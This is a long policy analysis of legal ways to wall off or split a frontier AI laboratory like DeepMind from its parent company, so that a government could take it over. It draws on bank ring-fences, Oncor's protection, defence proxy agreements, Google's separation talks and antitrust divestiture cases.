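Congress made exemptions harder to obtain in 2010. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation now has 60 days to object if an exemption would put its insurance fund at unacceptable risk. Omarova expects this to make little difference in a crisis, when every agency would be under the same pressure. The corporation had agreed to most of the earlier exemptions.

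A government taking over an AI unit in a crisis would want the unit to be separate, so it would be more likely to grant damaging exemptions in the years before. If a Chinese laboratory pulled ahead, for instance, Alphabet might ask to pool the unit's reserved machines with its own for one very large training run, and a regulator worried about national competitiveness would find it hard to refuse. Each exemption might be sensible, yet together they could leave the unit unable to run alone. This risk would be smaller if every exemption expired on a fixed date and the parent had to restore the earlier arrangement by then. The Federal Reserve tied its six exemptions of 2007 to a temporary lending programme and ended them all in March 2010.

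### Why Oncor's ring-fence held

The strongest American evidence that a subsidiary can be insulated from its parent comes from Oncor, which operates the largest power network in Texas. In 2007 a group of private investment firms bought Oncor's parent, TXU, mostly with borrowed money, and renamed it Energy Future Holdings. Energy Future Holdings also owned Luminant, which generated power, and TXU Energy, which sold it to households. According to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, consumer advocates insisted on a ring-fence so that losses in power generation could not harm Oncor.

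The ring-fence rested on several legal documents. A contract that Law Insider reproduces refers to an order from the state's utility regulator, the governing agreements of Oncor and its holding company, a 2007 separation agreement, and an agreement on investors' rights. Oncor Holdings' *Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2014 describe the main measures. Independent directors formed a majority on the boards of both companies. The two companies kept separate books from the rest of the group, and neither side could support the other's borrowing. In November 2008 Oncor also sold 19.75 per cent of itself to a company backed by a Canadian pension manager and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

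These measures were partly a defence against "substantive consolidation", in which a bankruptcy court treats several companies as one and uses all their assets to pay all their creditors. A court is more likely to do this when the companies have mixed their money and records. The minority investor also protected Oncor, because it had bought a share of Oncor alone and would have fought any attempt to use Oncor's assets to pay the parent's debts.

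Energy Future Holdings and most of its subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy on 29 April 2014, but Oncor stayed out of the proceedings. *How TXU's 'bankrupt' owners could still win* (Laughlin, 2014) described the failure of a $44 billion buyout that had languished for years. Net income at Oncor's holding company, whose accounts reflect almost nothing but Oncor, rose from $422 million in 2013 to $439 million in 2014. Oncor also invested $1.1 billion that year and issued $250 million in new long-term debt, so lenders evidently trusted the ring-fence.

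Oncor's separation from its parent was incomplete. The parent's retail and generation business still provided a quarter of Oncor's revenue, and an Oncor filing on CapEdge shows that the parent administered some of Oncor's employee benefits until the end of 2014. At that date, affiliates owed the holding company and Oncor $262 million, more than half of it for taxes. That was about 3 per cent of the two companies' equity, or 7 per cent excluding goodwill, so the debt would have been within even the 10 per cent limit for a single affiliate under section 23A.

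The parent had also exploited Oncor without touching its assets, by using the value of its stake in the company to raise more debt. The credit-rating agency Moody's responded by lowering its outlook for Oncor from stable to negative, and said the ring-fence was "beginning to show signs of pressure", according to the Dallas Observer's *Will the Firewall Protecting Oncor From Its Basketcase Parent Company*. A parent might do the same with an AI unit. If Alphabet pledged its DeepMind shares to lenders, a government that took over DeepMind would have to deal with those lenders as well as with Alphabet.

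Oncor's protection lasted when section 23A's did not, partly because removing it would have required so many people to agree. The Federal Reserve could exempt a bank from section 23A's limits by letter, often at the request of the group that wanted the money. At Oncor, the state regulator was responsible for electricity customers, the independent directors for Oncor and the minority investor for its own stake, and none of them had much reason to rescue the parent. The parent's failure also did not threaten the national economy, whereas in 2007 and 2008 regulators thought that refusing to help the affiliates might cause the banks to fail too.

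A bigger reason was that Oncor could already support itself. It owned $12.5 billion in property, plant and equipment, mostly its network, and earned its income from charges that regulators had approved. If a retailer in the group failed, households would still need the wires, and another retailer would pay to use them. Independent directors and separate books protected Oncor's business, but they would do far less for DeepMind Technologies, which earns all its revenue from affiliates, or for xAI, whose losses SpaceX has to cover.

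People at the parent also had little to gain from damaging Oncor. The parent's creditors wanted to sell its stake for as much as possible, so they needed the network to run well. If the state seized a parent's AI unit, the parent would have a similar interest only if it expected compensation linked to the unit's value or hoped to get the unit back.

Even with this goodwill, changing Oncor's owner took almost four years. Jones Day (2014), a law firm that advised Oncor, describes two failed attempts to sell the parent's stake, one of which ended when the winner of an auction did not obtain regulatory clearance. Sempra, a Californian energy company, acquired the stake in March 2018. Oncor could wait because a power line does much the same job from year to year. An AI unit without a settled owner might lack money for new chips, and could fall a generation behind in far less time.

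### Directors approved by the government

American defence rules go further by excluding a company's owner from many of the company's decisions. They apply when a foreign business owns an American company that needs access to classified information. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency will not clear the company until the owner accepts an arrangement that limits its influence. Under the rules, in part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the arrangement depends on how much control the owner has. An owner with full control usually accepts a special security agreement or a proxy agreement.

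Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner keeps some representatives on the subsidiary's board, but outside directors must outnumber them. The outside directors must be American citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the owner, and the government has to approve them. They form a committee with the board's cleared executives to keep classified and export-controlled information away from the owner. BAE Systems, Inc., the American arm of Britain's largest defence company, operates under such an agreement. Because the owner still influences strategy and budgets, the government generally has to find that the subsidiary's access to the most sensitive secrets serves the national interest, although Congress has exempted some companies from close allies.

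A proxy agreement removes almost all of the owner's control. The owner hands its votes to a small group of cleared American citizens, again with the government's approval, who sit on the board and run the company independently. The owner still receives the profits and can veto a short list of decisions, including selling the company or most of its assets, merging it, mortgaging its property and putting it into bankruptcy. Because so little foreign influence remains, the company can work on the most sensitive secrets without the special finding. The owner also keeps its shares, unlike TikTok's Chinese parent, which gave up majority ownership of the app's American venture.

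Both agreements also regulate daily operations. The subsidiary must control visits and electronic communications with its owner, and must get approval for the services they share, from payroll to computer networks. Officials can therefore reject a shared network because the owner could see into it, even if its price is fair. This power goes beyond section 23B, but its purpose is to keep secrets, and approval of a shared service does not oblige the owner to keep providing it.

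### Whether an American parent could be bound

Oncor's present owner, the American company Sempra, has accepted restrictions nearly as tight as those in a proxy agreement. According to Oncor's annual report for 2025, Sempra does not control the company, although it indirectly owns 80.25 per cent of it. Seven of the 13 directors must be "disinterested", with no material relationship to Sempra or any other owner in the previous ten years. Of the other six, Sempra chooses two, the minority investor chooses two, and two are current or former Oncor executives. The restrictions also limit Sempra's power over dividends, strategy and the use of Oncor's assets. Some changes to the restrictions need the Texas regulator's approval.

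Sempra agreed to all this because it could not buy Oncor without that regulator's consent, just as foreign defence companies accept American directors because they want classified contracts. Washington has less to bargain with in AI. Alphabet and SpaceX already own their AI units, so there is no pending acquisition to attach conditions to. Government contracts would give Washington some influence over SpaceX, which earns much of its launch revenue from federal agencies. Alphabet gets only a small part of its income from the government and could refuse such conditions.

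Existing security rules modestly restrict American parents. When a subsidiary holds a clearance, its parent must either hold one too or formally exclude itself from the subsidiary's classified information. American groups are therefore used to subsidiaries that cannot tell their parents everything. But the parent still appoints the board and can close the subsidiary or cut its budget.

Congress could impose something like a proxy agreement. Alphabet would probably argue that losing its votes amounted to a taking of property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. If the law named particular companies, they might also call it a bill of attainder, a legislative punishment without trial, which the Constitution forbids. It is hard to predict how the courts would rule. The government's case would be weaker than it is against foreign owners, because there would be no foreign state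 that might obtain secrets through the parent. The government would have to show that AI itself was dangerous enough to justify the restriction.

Voting rights also determine whether such an arrangement would help the state take over the unit. If Washington acquired Sempra's entire stake in Oncor, it could choose only two of Oncor's 13 directors. A ring-fence like Oncor's protects the company from any owner, including a government. A proxy agreement would bring the state closer to control, because people it had approved would already hold the votes. But those people are supposed to use their own judgement rather than follow official orders, so the law would have to specify when the government could replace or instruct them, and who could challenge that decision.

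None of these arrangements would force the parent to keep funding the subsidiary. Under the defence rules, a company with a proxy agreement should be financially viable without its owner, which is realistic for a business that sells equipment to the Pentagon but not for xAI. If proxy holders at xAI rejected SpaceX's wishes, SpaceX could withhold the next year's money. The proxy holders would be independent in practice only if SpaceX had committed several years' funding in advance or the government was ready to provide the money instead.

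### What the directors would need to know

The outside directors of defence subsidiaries are often retired military officers and senior officials, who know how to protect secrets and deal with the Pentagon. They would recognise a request to copy a model's weights to another affiliate as a transfer that needed their approval, but they might not see the same danger in a request for unlimited access to the model's answers. An affiliate could train its own model on those answers, a technique called distillation, and acquire much of the original's ability without receiving the weights.

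The directors would also need to understand the unit's computing well enough to notice when the parent was providing too little. A parent could supply the agreed number of chips and still slow the research by choosing older models or placing the chips in data centres with poor connections between machines. To judge a complaint from the researchers about delays, the directors would have to know roughly what the next training run required and whether there was an innocent explanation. They would also need to know who held the encryption keys to the weights, who could log in to the machines, and whether someone at the parent could lock the unit out. Finally, they would have to understand the results of tests for dangerous abilities, since these might be the reason for a takeover.

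Part-time directors could not check all this from papers prepared by the parent's managers. They would need engineers who worked only for them and had direct access to the records of who used the machines and who copied the weights. Recruiting directors would be harder if the law adopted Oncor's ten-year rule, which would exclude anyone who had worked for Google since 2016, including many of the people who best understand how its models are built. A shorter ban, combined with a duty to sell any shares in the group, would leave more candidates who could tell when the parent's engineers were misleading them.

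## Why Google refused to separate DeepMind

British and American banking rules are both based on the idea that a group can do business with some of its units walled off from the rest. Google considered a similar arrangement for DeepMind, on and off, for about six years and decided against it. The talks are the closest thing to a real attempt at separating a frontier AI unit from a conglomerate, and Google's reasons for refusing are the best argument against any such separation.

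### The talks, 2015 to 2021

Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014. The founders thought their work might lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and they did not want a company that answered to shareholders to control it alone. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026; excerpted in the magazine Colossus, March 2026), a history of DeepMind and its co-founder Hassabis, describes the founders' efforts to get more independence. Mallaby had unusual access to Hassabis, so the book probably gives DeepMind's view of the talks more fully than Google's.

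In 2015 Google created Alphabet as its parent company and turned several of its side businesses into sister companies. DeepMind's founders saw an opportunity in the reorganisation and proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three from outside both. To win a disputed vote, either side would have needed the support of two independent members.

By 2016 there was a term sheet, a short document that sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers draft the contracts. Pichai, who ran Google but not yet Alphabet, objected that AI was central to search and to the cloud business. In *Google DeepMind*, a later announcement to employees, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Google had been an "AI-first company" since that year. A structure designed for side businesses made little sense for research that Google wanted in all its main products.

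The founders then planned to turn DeepMind into a company limited by guarantee, a form that many British charities use. Instead of shareholders, such a company has members, who each promise to pay a small sum, often £1, if it fails. Its constitution can bar it from paying out profits. Under a later term sheet, Google would provide $15 billion over ten years and have a licence-back, which would let it keep using DeepMind's technology after the separation.

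That plan also failed, and the talks ended in 2021. Pichai had been chief executive of Alphabet since December 2019.

The $15 billion now looks like a bad deal for DeepMind. It comes to $1.5 billion a year, less than the group paid DeepMind's British company for research in 2024, and that company does not own the machines that train the models. Alphabet expects to spend up to $205 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), which at the top of that range is $15 billion in less than four weeks. Much of that spending is for cloud customers and for products such as Search, but even a small share of it would exceed what the term sheet offered. If DeepMind had signed and found no other investors, it would almost certainly have run short of computing power by now.

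### One laboratory, one reporting line

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Pichai and Hassabis told employees that this would speed up progress and help the company develop more capable systems more safely. But the researchers continued to work on separate continents, which, according to The Straits Times, complicated decisions and frustrated people in both places.

Google kept integrating DeepMind more closely with the rest of the company. In *Building for our AI future* (April 2024), Pichai announced changes to the teams working on models and on responsible AI, to simplify decisions and speed up the work. Google later moved the team behind the Gemini app, its consumer chatbot, into DeepMind. In June 2025 Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, a second job as Google's chief AI architect. Kavukcuoglu reported to Pichai in that job while still reporting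 to Hassabis at DeepMind. Pichai's memo set a goal of "more seamless integration" of models into products (Reuters, 2025).

When Hassabis stepped back in August 2026, Kavukcuoglu became head of the laboratory and reported only to Pichai (Constantin, 2026, *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*). According to 9to5Google (2026), the job covers Gemini model development, frontier research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for outside developers. Ring-fencing research from consumer products would split that job.

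Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thinks the August changes did not mean much because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day. Several engineers were more worried, and told Nolan (2026), for *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, that a longstanding firewall between DeepMind and Google might be breaking down. Google disputes this, saying that London remains central and that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

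Any firewall that remains between DeepMind and Google is not a legal one. It seems to have depended on distance and on a founder, Hassabis, with enough standing to refuse requests from California. By Constantin's account, Hassabis gained influence in 2024, when he demanded and got more control after an embarrassing failure of Google's image generator. But Google had made no binding promise to keep this arrangement and could change it by reorganising. Google's founders could also intervene directly. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) describes a meeting in April at which Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged hundreds of DeepMind employees to move faster.

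DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that in early September Google would move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into the organisation that handles public policy and lobbying. The team assesses Gemini models for risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that the team would lose independence, access to the models and some of its ability to detect threats.

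Moving the team that tests for dangerous abilities to another part of Google would also make a government takeover of DeepMind harder. A government that took control because DeepMind's models seemed dangerous would need the people who knew how dangerous they were, but those people would no longer work there. Under a British-style ring-fence, this testing would be a core activity, so Google could not have transferred the team without breaking the rules.

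### How the group sets DeepMind's income

The accounts of DeepMind Technologies, the British company, are a poor guide to whether it could survive alone, because all its revenue comes from affiliates and Alphabet, which controls them all, decides how much it earns. DeepMind charges the affiliates for research under service agreements and adds a margin to its fees. It measures the work it has delivered by "underlying financial results as agreed between parties".

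In 2024 DeepMind's revenue fell by £202 million, yet its profit rose from £113 million to £174 million. Staff and related costs rose by £186 million, but other administrative costs fell from about £564 million to £102 million, which DeepMind attributes to lower charges from group companies. The accounts do not identify which charges fell. An independent company could not save more than £400 million a year through a supplier's decision to bill someone else.

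DeepMind made its first profit in 2020, while its talks with Google were still going on. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* reported that the company made £43.8 million after its revenue more than tripled in a year, from £265.5 million to £826.2 million. DeepMind gave no specific reason for the jump, and ITPro mentioned a suggestion that creative accounting partly explained it. At the end of 2024, DeepMind's balance sheet still included a £1.1 billion capital contribution, without which its debts would have exceeded its assets by about £559 million.

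The British company does little business with outsiders. It paid its suppliers about £15 million in the first half of 2026, according to its official filing on payment practices, *Published reports* (2026). At that rate, its supplier payments would take more than 30 years to match what it was charged for staff in 2024.

These figures support Google's view that DeepMind is not a separate business, but Google's decision to organise it this way is part of the reason it isn't one. A law requiring arm's-length terms would make the accounts far more informative, but DeepMind would still need just as much money from Google.

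### The argument from integration

Google's announcements over the past few years contain the elements of a general argument against ring-fencing an AI unit. A frontier laboratory needs more money than almost any independent company can raise, and Alphabet can supply it from advertising profits, though SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that capital spending pushed Alphabet's cash flow below zero for the first time. The laboratory also needs chips, which Google designs itself and shares between research and products.

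Access to users was another reason to keep DeepMind within Google. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) put the Gemini app's audience at more than 950 million people a month. Their questions and complaints show researchers where a model fails. Google's *The AI opportunity* gave this as a reason for moving the app's team into DeepMind. It said closer contact would improve "feedback loops", get new models to users sooner and increase the efficiency of post-training, the later stage of development when researchers teach a model to follow instructions and behave well.

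If ring-fencing required DeepMind to sign a contract before using another team's machines, or to get a regulator's approval before sending a model to Search, every new model would take longer to build and release. Competitors without these restrictions would gain a few weeks each time. Researchers who wanted to work at the frontier would leave to join them, and a government that eventually took over the unit would get a second-rate laboratory.

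The wall would also cost money from the start, but it would help only if there was a takeover. Suppose it cost a group $1 billion a year in slower research and duplicated equipment, and the chance of a takeover was 2 per cent a year. The wall would then have to prevent $50 billion of damage during a takeover to be worth its cost. These numbers are illustrative, but $50 billion is less than five months of Alphabet's operating profit at its 2025 rate. The wall would be worth its cost if a botched takeover could cripple Search for that long, but probably not if the chance of a takeover was a tenth as high.

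### Whether the argument holds

The argument about money applies only to full separation, because a parent can keep funding a ring-fenced unit. Access to chips and users is a more serious difficulty, because a ring-fence regulates dealings between affiliates. The parent could still contract to supply computing or share what it learned from users, as long as the contract was precise enough and a regulator did not have to approve every exchange.

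Speed is harder to secure by contract. Google's experience after 2023 suggests that distance alone slowed its laboratories, even though they had the same owner and no legal barrier between them. Lawyers and independent directors would hardly have helped. But a bank-style ring-fence would restrict what the two sides pass to each other without requiring them to work in different cities, so researchers inside one could sit in California next to the people who build Search.

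Google's recent record does not settle whether integration produces better models. In August 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis told Nolan that the best available Gemini model trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and at least one Chinese laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI do not belong to conglomerates, while xAI and Meta's laboratory are part of larger groups, so neither structure had a clear advantage. Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) reported in late November that Gemini was competing more closely with OpenAI and Anthropic. Kavukcuoglu credited AI models that help to build their successors. The new reporting lines may also have helped, but the reorganisation was less than four months old, and Gemini 4 was in development before it.

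The success of Anthropic and OpenAI is also weaker evidence for a ring-fence than it looks. Both can sell shares to any willing investor and pay researchers in shares that might rise sharply. A ring-fenced DeepMind would have a single owner and could do neither without Alphabet's permission. It could take on the administrative work of an independent company while Alphabet still controlled its budget.

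Alphabet has accepted looser arrangements for other research. When Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop, Alphabet became a founding investor and agreed to supply it with cloud computing. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, an American company type that can weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Nolan reports that Dean told the New York Times that being outside a public company left the team freer to make decisions that were not purely financial. DeepMind's founders had wanted much the same freedom. *Google DeepMind's London AI drug spinout eyes $50bn valuation* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, was seeking new funding at a valuation of up to $50 billion.

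Alphabet can put research in a separate company, raise outside money for it and supply it with computing power by contract when it wants to. But Alphabet's main products depend on Gemini, not on Discovery Loop or Isomorphic Labs, so Pichai's 2016 objection is much stronger today.

Google would have had good commercial reasons to keep DeepMind even if separation had been easy, so its refusal doesn't show that separation was impossible. The talks don't show that it was possible either, because a term sheet can include a technology licence without settling who keeps the copies of the models, which machines go with the laboratory or what happens when the two sides disagree about a new discovery.

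The founders wanted to protect DeepMind from shareholders, but the same protections would also have obstructed a government. A state that acquired all Alphabet's rights under the 2015 proposal would have chosen three of the nine board members. Under the later plan, there would have been no shares to acquire, so the state would have had to replace the board members or pass a special law. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees say they resigned over Google's deal with the Pentagon in April 2026. Some of the people who care most about independence from Google might therefore object even more strongly to working for a government.

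Other parts of the plan would have made a takeover easier. A ten-year funding agreement would have given DeepMind a definite claim on Google's money, and the licence would have let Search keep using DeepMind's technology if DeepMind changed owners. The accounts show no comparable arrangements today.

### What a legal duty would have changed

DeepMind's founders had no leverage except their willingness to stay. Google could end the talks without legal consequences, and it did. British banks could not refuse to separate once Parliament had passed the ring-fencing law in 2013. Under a similar legal duty, Pichai could still have argued about the price of a licence or the number of independent directors, but he could not have kept DeepMind exactly as it was.

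The best time to require DeepMind's separation from Google would have been 2014, when Google needed DeepMind's shareholders to sell and a government with the right powers could have attached conditions to the purchase. Britain now screens acquisitions of AI companies under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which was passed seven years after Google bought DeepMind.

A duty that applied only to DeepMind could easily have failed, because Google could have given Google Brain the best machines and let DeepMind decline. Brain was a serious alternative. In 2017, Google researchers, several of them from Brain, published the transformer, the design that almost all of today's large language models use. The duty would have had to cover frontier research anywhere in the group. It would be easier to define now that Brain and DeepMind have merged, because most of that research is in one unit,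 but that unit would be much harder to separate from Google.

A law also could not make Google fund DeepMind generously. It could require several years of committed funding, but the $15 billion shows how quickly a fixed sum becomes inadequate. Linking the amount to the group's total spending on computing would work better, since the unit's budget would then grow with that spending. Alternatively, the law could let the unit sell some shares to outsiders if the parent refused to pay for its next large training run. Alphabet might then pay to avoid a share sale, which it would dislike.

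The most useful duty might have been a modest requirement that Google get a regulator's consent before moving important people, models or machines into or out of DeepMind. Google would have had to explain each reorganisation and describe how the unit could still be separated afterwards. It could still have merged the two laboratories, but officials would have known which company employed the researchers and who held the weights, and they could have objected when Google proposed to move the safety team.

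Britain has less power to impose such a duty than it had during the talks. Kavukcuoglu and Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important part of Google's work on AI for coding, have both moved from Britain to California, and The Straits Times reports that many of the leaders responsible for Gemini are now based there together. Hassabis remains in London to work on strategy. A British law could still bind DeepMind's British company, but most of the people who direct Gemini's development are now within reach of American law.

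## The case for splitting the AI unit off entirely

Some competition lawyers think a parent company will always find ways around a ring-fence, because it has both the motive and the means. They would make the parent give up the AI unit altogether.

The US Justice Department made this argument in a case about Google's advertising technology. In April 2025 a federal court found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges, where advertisers bid for space on websites, and for the software that publishers use to sell that space. The department wanted Google to sell its exchange, AdX. It argued that rules on conduct would require Google to act against its own economic incentives, and would turn the court and the government into "ad tech bureaucrats" who had to keep checking that it complied. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya,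 2026) describes evidence that Google found new ways to favour itself whenever it dropped a policy that customers disliked. Google had also violated remedies ordered by competition authorities in other countries.

A ring-fence around DeepMind would put Alphabet in a similar position, since it would have to spend years preparing to lose the laboratory. Alphabet could supply every chip the contract required and still send its best new engineers elsewhere. After a full separation, it would no longer control the laboratory's budget or managers.

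Ring-fences do not always fail. The Skeoch review found no evidence that British banks were evading theirs, and Oncor's survived its parent's bankruptcy. But research is harder to monitor than loans or power lines, because nobody records every idea that one researcher passes to another, while a bank supervisor can look up a loan between affiliates in the accounts.

### Which businesses to separate

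*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the American law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), contains the most developed proposal for breaking up AI companies. It divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. ChatGPT, for example, is an application that uses an OpenAI model, which ran on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's cloud. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing and also have interests in models and applications. A start-up may therefore have to rent computers from a competitor, which could overcharge it, copy its product or give its own applications earlier access to better models.

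The main proposal is to separate the cloud from models and applications. Cloud companies would then sell computing power to all customers, as utilities sell electricity, and would have no models of their own to favour. Regulators could let chips and cloud stay together if they decided the service worked better that way, because chips are closely connected to the machines around them.

Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separation to fair-treatment rules mainly because it is easier to enforce. A regulator only has to determine whether a company is in a forbidden line of business. To enforce fair treatment, it must audit prices and practices, or wait for complaints from customers who may be afraid to offend their supplier.

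Advocates of separation cite the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred American railroads from carrying most goods in which they had an interest, so that they could not favour their own coal over a rival's. But in 1909 the Supreme Court interpreted the act to let a railroad carry coal from a separate company whose shares the railroad owned. A law to separate AI businesses would have to ban common ownership explicitly, or a conglomerate could comply by creating a subsidiary.

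Narechania and Sitaraman propose a separation to increase competition, which a state planning a takeover may not care about. Their separation also would not isolate the AI unit. Google would have to part with its cloud business, but one company could still own both Gemini and Search, so a state that took over that company would get the search engine as well. To avoid this, the law would also have to separate models from applications.

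Other proposals would split the AI unit off entirely. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* calls more generally for separation between the layers. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* includes options to bar cloud companies from the market for foundation models, the large models on which others build products, and to bar the developers of those models from other AI markets. Under a strict version of the second rule, DeepMind would lose the Gemini app and its connection to Search, and with them the direct contact with users that Google considers valuable for research.

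Narechania and Sitaraman accept that integration may have technical benefits, especially where engineers can design chips for particular tasks. They are uncertain whether the benefits outweigh the harms, partly because companies have a financial interest in exaggerating the benefits, and would give an expert regulator the power to collect the technical evidence. Their argument is a good reason to investigate Google's claims about integration, but it does not show that separating DeepMind would do more good than harm.

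### Nationalising a laboratory in two parts

If financial markets reject OpenAI and Anthropic, Schneier and Sanders want the US government to nationalise both companies and separate their research from their computing. In each company, a "product innovation" part would resemble America's national laboratories, publicly managed and overseen by Congress. A "compute operations" part would run the models as a utility, under local or regional ownership and strict pricing rules. Researchers' pay would be in line with the civil service, and investors would get no generous payout.

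The essay concerns two standalone laboratories, and its plan would be much harder to apply to a conglomerate. OpenAI uses its computing to train and run its own models. Alphabet's data centres also serve Search, YouTube and outside cloud customers, so a utility that took them over would control machines the whole group needs. If the utility left them with Alphabet, the new public laboratory would have to rent computing from its former parent.

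A regulated utility could instead own the data centres and sell computing to both DeepMind and Search. That would closely resemble the separate cloud company that Narechania and Sitaraman want. But the government would then intervene in far more of Alphabet than its AI unit, which a ring-fence is supposed to avoid.

Schneier and Sanders recall that OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders feared what companies such as Google and Meta would do with AI. Nationalising only the two standalone laboratories could strengthen those conglomerates. Schneier and Sanders suggest that employees who dislike civil-service pay can leave for any private laboratory that still pays more. After a market collapse, those would most likely be laboratories that Alphabet and Meta could fund from advertising.

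### Why courts have refused to break up Google

A court can order a company that has broken competition law to sell part of its business (divestiture). In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, although he had already ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. His reasons are in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

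The government argued that Chrome, which uses Google Search by default, accounts for a fifth of all American searches. Mehta agreed that this helped Google but found that Google owed its position partly to lawful advantages, such as a better search engine. Earlier rulings require a clear causal link between the illegal conduct and the monopoly before a court breaks up a company. They also treat divestiture as best suited to monopolies created through acquisitions, and Google had built Chrome itself. The government had not shown that milder remedies would fail, and its own economist expected selling Chrome to move only about 7 per cent of the market to Google's rivals.

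Mehta also thought the separation would be "incredibly messy and highly risky". Chrome depends on Google for finance, marketing and human resources, and on its engineers and systems for sign-in, data storage and security. A Google witness said a divested Chrome might be only "a shadow" of the current product. Google had an interest in saying so, but Mehta was also highly sceptical that a new owner could avoid a serious loss of quality.

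AdX was a better candidate for divestiture than Chrome because, as the Department of Justice pointed out, AdX was a monopoly and part of Google's illegal conduct, while Chrome was neither. Judge Leonie Brinkema nevertheless refused in September 2026 to order its sale. According to Montoya, Brinkema considered a break-up too complex and criticised the government for not securing a buyer, even though interested companies had testified that they could not commit before examining the business. Digiday's *Google’s ad tech antitrust remedy phase explained* reports that Google internally estimated a transfer would take four years, including two just to move customers.

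Brinkema instead ordered Google to make its advertising systems work with competitors' products for six years, with a monitor to check compliance. The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief". But Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three federal attempts to break up large technology companies, all of which failed.

A court would be even less likely to separate DeepMind. Google's purchase of DeepMind gave it no monopoly, and OpenAI and Anthropic are strong competitors. DeepMind also depends on Google at least as much as Chrome does. A judge in a competition case would have to find an offence before ordering a break-up, and could not order one just because a future government might want to take the unit over.

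Litigation is also slow. The government filed the search case in October 2020. No witness at the first trial described generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. The government has appealed the remedies, and according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), it wants to stop Google sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, more than six years after the case began.

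### What a separation law would have to include

Congress could require separation by statute, without proof of any offence, as it did for banks and securities firms in 1933. This would remove the legal obstacles that defeated the Chrome and AdX proposals, but Congress would still have to deal with the practical ones.

Finding a buyer for DeepMind might be impossible, because almost any company rich enough to buy it would be another conglomerate. Alphabet could instead put the laboratory in a new company and give that company's shares to Alphabet's shareholders, as AT&T did with its regional telephone companies in 1984. But Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes. If the new company copied Alphabet's share classes, Page and Brin would control both. A law could prevent this by giving every share in the new company one vote.

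The law would also have to specify which people and assets would move. The Department of Justice (2025) submitted a 63-page proposed order for AdX to the court, which provided for a list of assets, a trustee to oversee the sale and a date for migrating customers. An order for DeepMind would have to cover researchers employed by other Alphabet companies and data centres shared with Search.

The new company would need an interim agreement with Google for computing, security and office systems until it could replace them. Mehta's ruling contains a similar arrangement, which requires Google to supply search results and advertisements to qualified competitors, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they develop their own technology. Google's search business would also need an agreement with the new company, such as a licence to keep using Gemini.

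The length of the interim agreement matters. If it were too short, DeepMind might have to stop a training run because it had nowhere else to run it. If it lasted four years, as Google estimated for AdX, and a government took over DeepMind in the second year, Google would still be operating the machines DeepMind used.

Divestiture orders usually forbid the seller to buy the business back. The government also wanted to stop Google from releasing another browser without the court's permission while the Chrome order was in force. A ban on buying DeepMind back would achieve little without a ban on rebuilding it, because Alphabet could start a new laboratory with its remaining engineers and chips. But while a ban on training frontier models lasted, Alphabet would have to buy them from DeepMind or a competitor. The law would also have to specify how large a stake Alphabet could hold in other laboratories,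 since Google has already invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

### What the unit would gain and lose

If the split worked, a state could take over DeepMind much more easily than today. The company would have its own staff, accounts and contracts, and no parent could move people or machines out of it just before a takeover. If its shares traded on a stock exchange, the government could also use their price as a starting point for compensation. Google Search would still need DeepMind's models, but it would buy access to them under a contract.

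If it were split off, DeepMind would lose Alphabet's funding. The Vickers commission had a similar concern about British retail banks, which it feared would lose their groups' support in a break-up. DeepMind could sell shares to outside investors, but they might lose interest, as Schneier and Sanders think could happen at OpenAI and Anthropic. The government could then have to rescue a laboratory that Alphabet would have kept funding.

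Supporters of separation can reply that OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier with outside investors' money and mostly rented computing power, so a laboratory does not need to own its data centres or share an owner with them. Anthropic rents computing power from Google, whose models compete with its own, so Google can supply a frontier laboratory that it does not control.

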